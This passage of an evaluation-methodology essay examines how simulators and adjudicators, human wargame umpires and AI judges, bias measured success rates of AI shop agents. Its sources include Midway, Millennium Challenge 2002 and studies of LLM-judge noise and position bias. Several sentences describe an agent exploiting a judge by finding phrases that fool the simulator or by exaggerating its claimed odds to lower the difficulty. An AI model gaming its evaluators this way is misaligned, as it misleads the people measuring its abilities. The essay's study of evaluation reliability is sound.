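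The reliability of that estimate depends on how often the simulator and the wholesalers disagreed about individual emails. Suppose the simulator accepted 10 emails that the wholesalers refused, and refused 2 that they accepted. The corrected figure then has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The 40 real answers alone give an estimate of 30% with a margin of about 14 points, so the evaluator would have done slightly better to ignore the simulator.

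If a better simulator agreed with the wholesalers on 36 of the 40 emails and was too generous on the other 4, the margin of error would fall to about 10 points. Reaching that margin with real trials alone would take about twice as many requests. So calibration saves real trials only if the simulator is already fairly accurate about individual emails, and getting the overall rate right may not be enough.

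The correction also applies only to the kind of email used to estimate it. If a newer agent writes more persuasive emails, or finds phrases that work on the simulator but not on a real wholesaler, the evaluator needs new real trials. Real trials can also miss rare events. If one request in 200 would lead a wholesaler to report the shop for fraud, there is only about an 18% chance of seeing this even once in 40 trials.

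Real trials are more useful for discovering what rare events can happen than for estimating how often they happen. Now that a real customer has faked a vote, an evaluator can have a simulated customer try the same thing on every later agent. But real customers will probably have thought of something else by then, as Anthropic's staff did when they tired of asking for discounts, so the evaluator will have to keep running trials in the real shop.

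## Whether an adjudicator can be neutral

Real trials can settle the consequences of only a few of an agent's actions, so an adjudicator has to rule on the rest. Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the U.S. Naval War College, argued that having no stake in the result isn't enough to make an adjudicator neutral. In *Adjudication* (2013), he wrote that the usual methods of running a wargame break down on novel problems, partly because people mistake adjudicators for impartial controllers when they are, in his view, "dominant players". His argument would apply even to the kind of person an evaluator would probably look for, such as a retired credit manager who has never heard of the company that built the agent.

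### The adjudicator as a player

Neutrality is fairly easy when two small units exchange fire. Physics limits what can happen, and a long record of similar fights shows how often each outcome occurs, so the adjudicator can roll dice against the statistics. No such record exists for propaganda during a regional nuclear war, so the adjudicator has to decide what could happen, what did happen, and what each team hears about it. Downes-Martin points out that adjudicators usually know no more about a novel problem than the players do. They are in effect writing rules that bind every side during the game, based on their own beliefs about how the world works.

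Expert advisers don't make an adjudicator neutral. Downes-Martin asks why they aren't playing if they understand the problem better than the players. One good answer, which he credits to his colleague Robert Rubel, is that a designer may put logistics experts in the control team so that supplies run realistically without taking up the players' time. But a side issue can then take over the game, because the people who care about it most are making the rulings.

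Some adjudicators also steer on purpose. In exploratory games, they choose the outcome that will make players face what the sponsor wants to study. An evaluator studying how shop agents handle payment disputes has a similar reason to let the supplier say yes.

Adjudicators have this much power because of their job, but the evidence that they use it badly is weaker. Downes-Martin relies on general psychology rather than studies of wargame adjudicators. He cites, for example, experiments in which the least skilled quarter of people rated themselves above average, and others in which people kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. A 2009 deterrence game at the College recorded what the players believed about each other, as he recommends, but it didn't collect the same information from the adjudicators.

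His argument also applies less to familiar questions. Wholesalers have spent centuries deciding whether to trust new customers, and some keep records. The argument applies more if the agent does something no business has done before, such as sending 400 individually researched credit requests in an hour.

### Whether a plausible ruling is enough

Many wargamers at the 2022 forum would reply that a ruling only has to be plausible, since the purpose of a game is to study the players' decisions. For example, Pauly found, as Burns and colleagues summarise his research, that senior American policymakers in Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when doing so would have given them an advantage and even when the control team asked them outright whether they would. Umpires may have misjudged some of the battles, but those errors alone are unlikely to have produced the same reluctance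 in game after game.

Bad rulings can still distort players' decisions. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel describes a commander who learns what percentage of the force is gone but not why, because the umpires have run out of time or don't know themselves. The commander has to guess what went wrong before making the next move, so an analyst who studies that move may learn more about the umpires than about the commander.

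Some people at the forum also accepted much of what Downes-Martin had said. Startin told the forum that the Navy's email games aren't really two-player games, because the white cell is a player too. His team has a lead adjudicator check whether each ruling was fair.

The defence doesn't work when the aim is to measure success. Suppose suppliers refuse credit in 100 runs and the agent responds by offering a deposit in 60 of them. That is informative even if the adjudicator was too strict, provided a real supplier might have sent the same refusal. But if the finding is that the agent won credit in 30 runs out of 100, it depends partly on the adjudicator's opinion of suppliers. Dupree, whose laboratory occasionally reports numbers from its games, called such numbers "meaningless" without an account of the context and how tightly the game was controlled.

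### How control teams go wrong

Most of what wargamers have written about biased adjudication comes from experience. Weuve and colleagues began their list of wargame "pathologies" by recalling games that had failed, and say their approach is not strictly scientific. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it does not show how common each problem is.

One entry is the undocumented "hand wave". An umpire short of time may let a Marine brigade join its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown this can be done, or may skip calculating whether the fuel would last. Rubel thinks this is sometimes justified in games about future forces, as long as someone writes the assumption down. If nobody does, the analyst later credits the players with the brigade's arrival. Skipping ahead in time has a similar effect. Military games have to finish on schedule, so the director may jump a week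 to reach the next phase, and the umpires then assume all the decisions the players would have made that week. Rubel had seen few if any reports that admitted this.

The same problem can go unnoticed in a computer program for years. When Rubel's colleagues used a simulation called the Rand Strategic Assessment System to decide the results of a student game, the officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining. It took extensive digging to find that the program treated Blue's tactical aircraft as only 25% effective at night. Somebody had apparently written that rule before night-vision goggles and infrared imaging arrived, and no update since had changed it. The program applied its rules consistently and had no stake in the result, but it still favoured Blue's opponent.

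Controllers may also come to want one side to win. Weuve and colleagues warn that those who play the enemy, or who sit with a team of players, can forget that they work for the control team and start "playing to win". This is plausible, because a person who spends three days thinking as the enemy commander will probably want the enemy's plan to succeed, but they give no specific example of it happening.

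The testimony about pressure from sponsors is better, although much of it comes from one person. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes a major game in which a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design halfway through. Analysts could no longer relate what they had learned before the change to what they learned after it, and the sponsor lost information the game was supposed to provide. Such people have often invested in a concept and want it to do well, and they may not think they are interfering.

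Rank can have the same effect even when no money or favourite concept is involved. In another of Downes-Martin's cases, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, and the director lacked the skill and courage to object. This seriously damaged the results, which were meant for a serving four-star officer.

In 2017 Downes-Martin chaired a working group of experienced wargamers, half of whom worked out how they would rig a game. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson et al., 2017) lists their methods, which include putting advocates of a new concept on the adjudication team, using a simulation that nobody can inspect, and leaving out the experts who know how the equipment works. The group concluded that sponsors should never adjudicate or play Blue, though they may play Red. But it also gave designers advice that sounds difficult to follow,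 which was to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor would accept the findings, without letting those preconceptions drive the play or the analysis.

Expertise formed in peacetime is a less deliberate source of error. Pellegrino's doubt about repelling 20 bombers at sea applies to his players as well as his adjudicators. Downes-Martin adds that experienced people often overrate their control over events that depend on chance, because they remember their successes and forget the part luck played. He bases this on research on people in general.

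Adjudicators may also start from what a player claims. In a matrix game, the player names the desired result before anyone argues against it, and a team with a new weapon usually knows more about it than the umpire does. War on the Rocks reports an example from Unified Vision 2001, an American exercise. The control team told the Red commander, Paul Van Riper, that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. The control team simply assumed that future sensors would find them. The adjudicators accepted a claim about new technology, which isn't quite the same as anchoring, where an early figure pulls later estimates towards it. Epstein has measured anchoring in AI judges.

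### The rehearsal for Midway

A well-known story about a biased umpire concerns the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway in June 1942. According to *H-006-1*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's overview of the battle, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled the officer's actions "impossible", and the Japanese side got its lost forces back.

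The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by its curator Rob Doane, gives a more careful account. The game took place aboard the battleship Yamato from May 1 to 4. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the host admiral, ran the game and was its chief umpire. When the American player sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, another umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga sank but was afloat again in a later game about operations against New Caledonia and Fiji.

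The only witness to have described this is Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded Akagi's air group and co-authored a 1951 book about the battle. No record of the game survives. Fuchida wrote that Ugaki often overruled the umpires, and that every operation in the plan succeeded "without the slightest difficulty". But his book was critical of the wartime leadership, and historians have found him wrong about other events. For example, he claimed that the Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show they were still in their hangars.

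Doane also argues that Ugaki's ruling was reasonable. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and missed every time, because high-altitude bombers could not hit a fast, manoeuvring ship. The nine hits were therefore a poor prediction of the battle, even though American dive bombers did destroy both Akagi and Kaga on the first day.

This doesn't show that Ugaki was neutral. By Doane's account, he also doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive, which was a mistake. The best test would be whether he ever overturned an unlikely result that favoured Japan, but nobody can apply it without the records. An adjudicator can give a defensible ruling and still be biased if he looks for faults only in the rulings he dislikes.

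Downes-Martin uses a different incident from the same games, in which the Japanese staff dismissed the possibility that American carriers would appear on their flank. This is much closer to what happened at Midway, and it supports his argument better than the dice incident does. His sources for it include Fuchida's book.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge, an exercise the US military held in July and August 2002, is much better documented. It combined real troops with simulated ones to try out a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports over 13,500 participants in 25 locations and describes the exercise as "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

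Van Riper again commanded Red. He set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. It is the account of one party, who felt he had been prevented from fighting properly. But it gives the control team's stated reasons as well as his own, and it rates several of the problems as minor, including a simulated news service that favoured Blue.

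The main dispute concerns Red's missile attack on the Blue fleet. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare examined the hits and judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The control team ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. A fault in the linked simulations, discovered later, had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by those missiles and reassessed the results, which saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam.

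According to Van Riper, the control team had worked backwards to its figure from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He wrote that the same imbalance affected land and air forces throughout.

Other restrictions came from practical limits:

- Red could not start any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because there were too few staff to run the exercise around the clock. After the second change to this rule, Blue could start fights on land at night and Red could not.
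- The control team refused a request to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft. The schedule for moving Blue's forces was running on a computer with limited memory, and the operators could not stop or change it.
- Red had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted, while Blue received equipment that did not exist yet. Blue fired 117 missiles of a type of which the first 50 would not be available until a year after the date of the scenario.

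All of this could have happened without anyone wanting Blue to win. A shortage of computer memory protected the transport aircraft, but the result for Blue's planners was the same as if the control team had been on their side.

On July 29 the exercise's director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The stated reason was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landing, so the control team had to rearrange Red's forces to match the live events. The orders specified which of Red's air defence units were already destroyed and which had their radars switched on. Van Riper wrote that from then on the director and Blue's senior mentor decided the main conditions on the battlefield. He and Joint Forces Command disagree on some details, but Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's own review also acknowledged limits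 on Red's free play that secured a Blue victory.

### When control may raise sunk ships

The organisers had a reasonable case for refloating the fleet. They had spent more than two years preparing, and thousands of people were waiting to take part in events that needed the ships. If the early losses had stood, they might have learned little beyond the danger of a missile attack. Refloating the ships let the control team study the landing as well. Organisers of a cyber exercise may similarly declare that a failed attack has worked.

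But the control team should then have recorded that the attack sank the ships and that the team put them back. Instead, it ruled that most of them had never sunk, which turned a scheduling decision into a finding about Blue's defences. Van Riper warned that an assessment based on the simulations would differ greatly from one based on the control team's rulings.

The exercise's aims made this worse. Its directive said that the events should "demonstrate and assess" the new concept. Restoring lost ships does little harm to a demonstration, which is meant to show how the parts fit together, but in an assessment the losses are part of the result. Overriding the Red commander for the rest of the exercise is also harder to justify, because the landing that the control team had saved then took place against an enemy that could no longer adapt.

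Kaga's return is easier to excuse, because planners could reasonably want to know how the later operation would go with a full fleet. They would have misled themselves only if they had then concluded that Japan could fight both battles without losing a carrier.

### Biases in AI judges

A language model has no career to protect or superiors to please, as Ugaki did, but it can still be a biased umpire. Researchers have found biases in models mostly by having them compare two answers to the same question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports two such tests. In the first, models judged pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and otherwise it usually preferred whichever answer came first. The second test padded some answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and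 an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Those models are now obsolete and their figures are a poor guide to current ones, but bias towards one position has lasted through several generations. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges on more than 150,000 comparisons and found that the bias was not random. It varied a lot between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on how far apart the two answers were in quality. This is awkward for adjudication because evaluators most need help with close cases.

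A model's preference for its own writing is harder to interpret, because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by using questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. But they were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

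All three studies are about grading, whereas an adjudicator usually rules on a single action. Order matters most if the adjudicator reads one argument that the supplier would agree and another that it wouldn't. Length could matter whenever the agent writes an email, because a simulated wholesaler reads the whole email and a real one may stop after the first paragraph. A model's preference for its own text could matter if the same model runs both the agent and the wholesaler, because the wholesaler might then find the agent's prose unusually convincing. A bias measured on mathematics problems may not be the same size for letters about credit.

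### Which human faults carry over

A simulator can make an error that closely resembles an undocumented hand wave. If it confirms an order for 40 lamps but leaves the stock unchanged, it gives the agent an unearned benefit and keeps no record of doing so. The models tested by Liu and colleagues often made similar errors. The umpire does this to save time and the model does it by mistake, but the analyst has the same problem afterwards.

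The problem of peacetime expertise also applies to models. A model learns about suppliers from what people have written about them, and little of that concerns suppliers dealing with AI agents. It may also have read far more polite business letters than accounts of unanswered emails. This could explain why the simulated customers in Chen's study of the matchmaking service were too keen to keep talking, although the study didn't test the cause.

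Sponsor pressure reaches a model through its instructions. Ruan and colleagues openly told their simulator to bring about harm so that they could find faults, and this exposed more failures. An AI company testing its own agent could produce fewer failures by telling the simulated supplier that it badly needs new customers. The pressure acts on the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide which runs to publish, because they have careers to consider.

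The comparison is weaker for controllers who play to win. The human controllers had forgotten their role, while a model instructed to be a difficult supplier may refuse every offer because it is overdoing its role, though the results may look alike. An evaluator can try to correct the model by rewriting its instructions, which may not help with a person who has started to enjoy the contest.

Rank is only an analogy here. Ugaki's umpires had to go on serving under him after the game. A simulated supplier might give way because the agent claims in an email to be a finance director, but it would be accepting a claim in the text, which is closer to anchoring than to deference to rank.

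## How far results change when the adjudicator changes

An evaluator can measure how far a particular result depends on the adjudicator by giving the same actions to several adjudicators, and to one adjudicator twice, and counting the outcomes that change. Epstein did this in October 2026 with 378 actions from nine games of a single exercise. Epstein founded the consultancy that built the exercise and sells similar ones, and so has an interest in finding that methods of adjudication matter. The logs are available on request, but the software is not.

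### One set of actions, several adjudicators

The exercise simulates the aftermath of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Players in seven roles, including the laboratory, outside investigators and a regulator, argue over what the evidence proves about the agents' intentions. A player submits an action with reasons it might succeed or fail, and states the odds that it will work. The adjudicator uses these to set a difficulty and a modifier, and the software rolls a 20-sided die. The action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

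Each of the nine games has 42 actions, all from a fixed script. The games combine three standards of evidence with three sets of dice rolls, so much of the text recurs. Epstein gave every logged action to new adjudicators but kept the original roll, so the dice could not explain any change from pass to fail.

Epstein compared rigid, semi-rigid, free and panel adjudication. The rigid formula sets the difficulty from the player's stated odds and the modifier from the number of reasons for and against. A semi-rigid AI judge may adjust the difficulty and modifier within limits, while a free one sets both and treats the player's odds as one more claim. In the panel, four AI judges rule freely and the estimative method combines their odds.

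The single judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel added DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6.

In Epstein's worked example, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The formula subtracts 60 from 100, divides by 5 and adds 1, which gives a difficulty of 9. A 20-sided die shows 9 or more 60% of the time, so this difficulty only converts the player's claim into a target for the roll. A +2 modifier then raises the roll to 12, and the action succeeds. Gemini, ruling freely on the same action, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the roll of 10 failed.

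In effect, this action had a 70% chance of success under the rules and a 45% chance under Gemini. The outcomes differ only if the die shows a number from 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. Counting changed outcomes therefore misses many differences in the odds.

### How often a judge overrules itself

About six weeks after the first runs, Epstein had both judges rule on the same actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

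| | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change to expect from noise alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| Left over | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |

The top two rows are noise floors, which show how often each judge contradicts itself. Two judges with identical views would contradict each other about as often, so Epstein subtracts the average of the two noise floors in the fourth row. Swapping the judge then accounts for only about 3 points under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure that the true figure isn't zero. An evaluator who reran a free test with another company's model and saw 17.5% of outcomes change would probably blame the new model, although rerunning it with the old model might have changed nearly as many.

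Among the semi-rigid judges, Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though it kept the formula's difficulty in only 16.4% of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 92.9%. Copying the formula therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' consistency. Opus seems to have departed from the rules in much the same way each time.

These noise floors are approximate. Epstein left the models at their default settings and didn't pin their versions, so some of the change may come from model updates during the six weeks. The Opus repeats also ran inside an agent program, while the comparison with Gemini used direct calls to both models.

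A test with older, smaller judges found a similar amount of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. This measures something slightly different from Epstein's similar figure for free adjudication. Two runs picked at random would contradict each other between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how the noise is spread across questions. The noise was spread very unevenly. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly a third of the questions, and went against its own majority more than 20% of the time on 8 of the 29. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons may be steadier. Matching the 50-run verdict 95% of the time took a majority vote of 11 runs.

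A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that almost always repeat their own rulings but are badly biased towards answers in one position. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Epstein's exercise has no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that the semi-rigid rulings were any better than the free ones.

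Semi-rigid adjudication, the steadier method, also raises a concern because its formula sets the difficulty from the player's own claimed odds. A player that claims a 90% chance gets a difficulty of 3. Epstein measured how closely each judge's difficulty followed these claims, on a scale where −1 means that the judge repeated the claim and 0 means that the claim didn't predict the difficulty at all. Under semi-rigid adjudication the figure was −0.93 for Gemini and about −0.6 for Opus. Under free adjudication it was −0.31 for Gemini, between −0.14 and −0.41 for Opus, and close to zero for the panel. As Epstein acknowledges, wargame tables normally use data that the player can't influence. An agent that exaggerated its chances would presumably gain most from the most consistent adjudicators.

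### The same number of passes, different winners

The formula passed 271 of the 378 actions and the panel passed 279. The panel changed 40 of the formula's outcomes, but the totals differ by only 8 because it turned 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Gemini under the semi-rigid method also passed 279 actions but changed only 18 of the formula's outcomes, so it must have disagreed with the panel about at least 22 actions.

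When the adjudicator changes, some runs switch from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, but the pass count shows only the net change. If two adjudicators are about equally generous, most of their disagreements cancel out. Suppose one simulated wholesaler favors shops that offer deposits and another favors shops with trade references. Each might grant credit to 30 shops in 100, but a developer who studied the successful emails would draw different conclusions from each set.

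The number of actions passed sometimes changed with the judge. Gemini's free rulings passed 251 actions (66%), while Opus's passed 280 or 287 (up to 76%), depending on how Epstein called the model. Epstein is right that checking the pass rate can miss a great deal, but evaluators shouldn't assume that the pass rate itself will stay the same when the judge changes. Epstein also estimates that around 60% of the changes free judges made to the formula's outcomes were within the judges' own noise. The share for the panel is unknown because Epstein didn't run it twice.

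Human committees produce the same pattern. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, yet they disagreed about 203. If the conference had repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The similar acceptance rates therefore gave little information about whether a particular borderline paper would be accepted.

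### Conclusions that rest on a few rulings

Before the experiment, the consultancy had published four findings from the exercise. For each finding, Epstein counted how many of the 378 rulings could affect it and how many of the nine games would still have produced it. "First runs" covers six AI adjudicators, and "second runs" covers the four that Epstein repeated.

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Formula | First runs | Second runs |
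|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 games | 9 | 8–9 |
| Access for outside investigators | 76 | 3 games | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 games | 6–9 | 6–7 |
| Investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 games | 7–8 | 7–8 |

The top two findings depend on a running total that many rulings raise or lower, so one odd ruling seldom matters. Each of the other two depends on a single named action succeeding. The finding about the next generation of agents changed under four of the six AI adjudicators, and the panel raised it from six games to nine. It changed again every time Epstein reran a judge, rising once and falling three times. A reader who took six games out of nine as a fact about AI agents would have been relying on about 15 rolls and on which judge happened to rule.

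Epstein recommends counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the quality of the judge. This is sensible, but the count doesn't fully predict how much a finding will change under a different judge. The finding that rests on 11 rulings changed less than the one that rests on 15, and about as much as the one that rests on 76. How close each ruling was to going the other way must matter too. A total built from 190 rulings can also cross its threshold if it was already close. Epstein offers the rule as a hypothesis, which seems right for a pattern drawn from four findings.

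Medical trials have tested the same idea with far more data. In many trials, doctors at each hospital report events such as strokes, and a central committee of experts then decides which reports to accept. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* examines a trial of 11,140 people with diabetes. The doctors reported a main outcome in 2,443 of them, and the committee confirmed 2,077 of these and added 48 that the doctors had missed. The estimated benefit of blood-pressure treatment was 8% with the doctors' reports and 9% with the committee's. Similarly, *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a review of 47 trials in which, on average, it made no difference who judged the events.

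Part of the reason is that a trial compares two groups, so if a strict committee rejects the same share of events in both, the comparison stays the same. In the diabetes trial, the number of patients with an event fell by 13%, and a study that reported only that count would have had a different result. A single agent's success rate has no comparison group, so a change of adjudicator can shift it in the same way.

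*Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* found no overall effect in a large stroke trial, but the committee's decisions could affect the results for particular diagnoses, such as a second stroke. The researchers advise caution because there were few such events and they ran many tests.

### Whether human experts would be steadier

No human has ruled on Epstein's 378 actions, so nobody knows whether a wargamer would do better than 15.9%. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' decisions. Until then, the nearest comparisons come from other professions.

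Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners after about seven months (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). Each examiner judged 25 pairs of prints they had seen before, without being told that the pairs were repeats. They repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and about 90% of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. When they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive" rather than the opposite answer.

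A reversal rate of about 10% lies between those of Epstein's semi-rigid and free judges, but the tasks are too different to rank the judges. The closer similarity is that in both cases, much of the apparent difference between two judges is inconsistency within each of them. For prints from different fingers, examiners contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted each other. In Epstein's experiment, noise would account for 57% of the disagreement between Opus and Gemini under semi-rigid adjudication and 84% under free adjudication.

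Experts can also disagree because they hold different views, and repeating the test won't remove that disagreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to people describing mental health problems. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third focused on the person's culture, so an average of their ratings would match none of these approaches.

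Adjudicators agree more often when the question is narrower. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers checked software specifications against detailed criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single AI judgement agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts gave overall ratings to packaged skills for medical research agents and chose the same rank for only 28 of 75. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reports a similar contrast. Committees and local doctors agreed on the cause of death 88% of the time in one trial, but in another they agreed only 54% of the time on whether the treatment was to blame for an event. Judging whether a supplier would trust a stranger is more like judging whether a treatment was to blame than identifying a cause of death.

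The most direct comparison of people and models comes from the Thai bar exam. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same 15 essays and marking rules to three trained examiners and 26 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the examiners was 0.36, while agreement among three leading models was 0.77. But on the ten essays where the rules were clear, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the models did.

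The other five essays answered a question for which the rules didn't say how to mark an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute. On the disputed essays, two examiners gave between 6 and 8 marks out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 marked in or near the majority's range, and none consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. One strict examiner and a handful of essays are too few to show how often models miss a minority view, but the same thing could happen with rulings on the shop's supplier. Some credit managers would refuse any business without accounts, however good its email, and an evaluator who saw several models agree to grant credit might never learn that such managers exist.

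### What a panel of AI judges adds

A panel helps most if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, but to only one if their errors are perfectly correlated.

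Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between four and six independent judges.

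More capable judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models to a larger group of leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Evaluators should therefore not choose a panel for its independence alone.

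Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote of a ten-judge panel as separate evidence, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each question once.

Epstein couldn't measure shared errors without knowing the right answers. If the judges' errors were correlated as they were in the other two studies, the four-judge panel would be equivalent to between 1.5 and 1.8 independent judges. Removing any one judge changed the outcome in only 3.8% of cases, so no single model determined the results. This doesn't show that the panel was reliable, because removing one judge would also rarely change the outcome if all four made the same errors.

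The panel's disagreements barely predicted which rulings were fragile, although Epstein had also expected them to do so. Disagreement has to be measured in chances of success, because the difficulty numbers alone can mislead. On one action the judges set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, but once Epstein included their modifiers, the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. By this measure, the panel changed 9.1% of the formula's outcomes when its members were close together and 10.5% when they were far apart.

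Other studies have found disagreement and difficulty more informative. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1% of the time when it wasn't. Ulery and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners repeated 92% of their matches on comparisons they had rated easy or moderate, and 69% on those they had rated difficult. These results may not conflict with Epstein's, because Epstein counted a ruling as fragile if it differed from the formula's, and four judges can agree closely that the formula is wrong. No one has tested whether a wide spread predicts which rulings the panel would change on a second run.

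The judges could also have said they were unsure. Epstein counted any ruling with a stated confidence below 0.4 as "not sure", but the lowest confidence among the panel's 1,511 individual rulings was 0.56. Other models behave similarly. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna legal questions for which none of the listed answers was correct, and the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could often estimate how likely they were to be right, but they were no more likely to abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100.

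Stated confidence may still be useful if the evaluator sets the right cut-off. With GPT-6 Luna, treating anything below 0.90 as unsure removed many of the wrong choices, but the researchers needed questions with known answers to find that cut-off. Epstein had no such questions, so the 0.4 cut-off was a guess and may have been too low.

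## How errors in rulings become errors in capability estimates

Epstein could count how many outcomes changed when the adjudicator changed, but had no correct answers to check the rulings against and so could not tell which were wrong. An evaluator can work out how much wrong rulings could distort a success rate by assuming an error rate and calculating its effect.

### One ruling

Let *p* be the chance that a real supplier would accept the agent's request for credit. The adjudicator passes requests that would really work at rate *s*, and requests that would really fail at rate *f*. So *f* is the rate of false passes, and 1 − *s* is the rate of false fails. The evaluator sees only *q*, the share of all requests that pass:

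*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the true share of working requests, *p*, is 0.7, a lenient adjudicator that passes 95% of working requests and 30% of failing ones gives a measured rate of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 75.5%. A strict adjudicator that passes 80% of working requests and 5% of failing ones gives 57.5%.

The same adjudicator can overrate one agent and underrate another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured rate is too high when *p* is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*) and too low when *p* is above it. This threshold is 0.86 for the lenient adjudicator and 0.20 for the strict one. If only 10% of an agent's emails would really work, even the strict adjudicator would overrate it, at 12.5%, because nine emails would fail for every one that worked.

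An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the equation to recover the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For the lenient adjudicator, (0.755 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) gives 0.7 again. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

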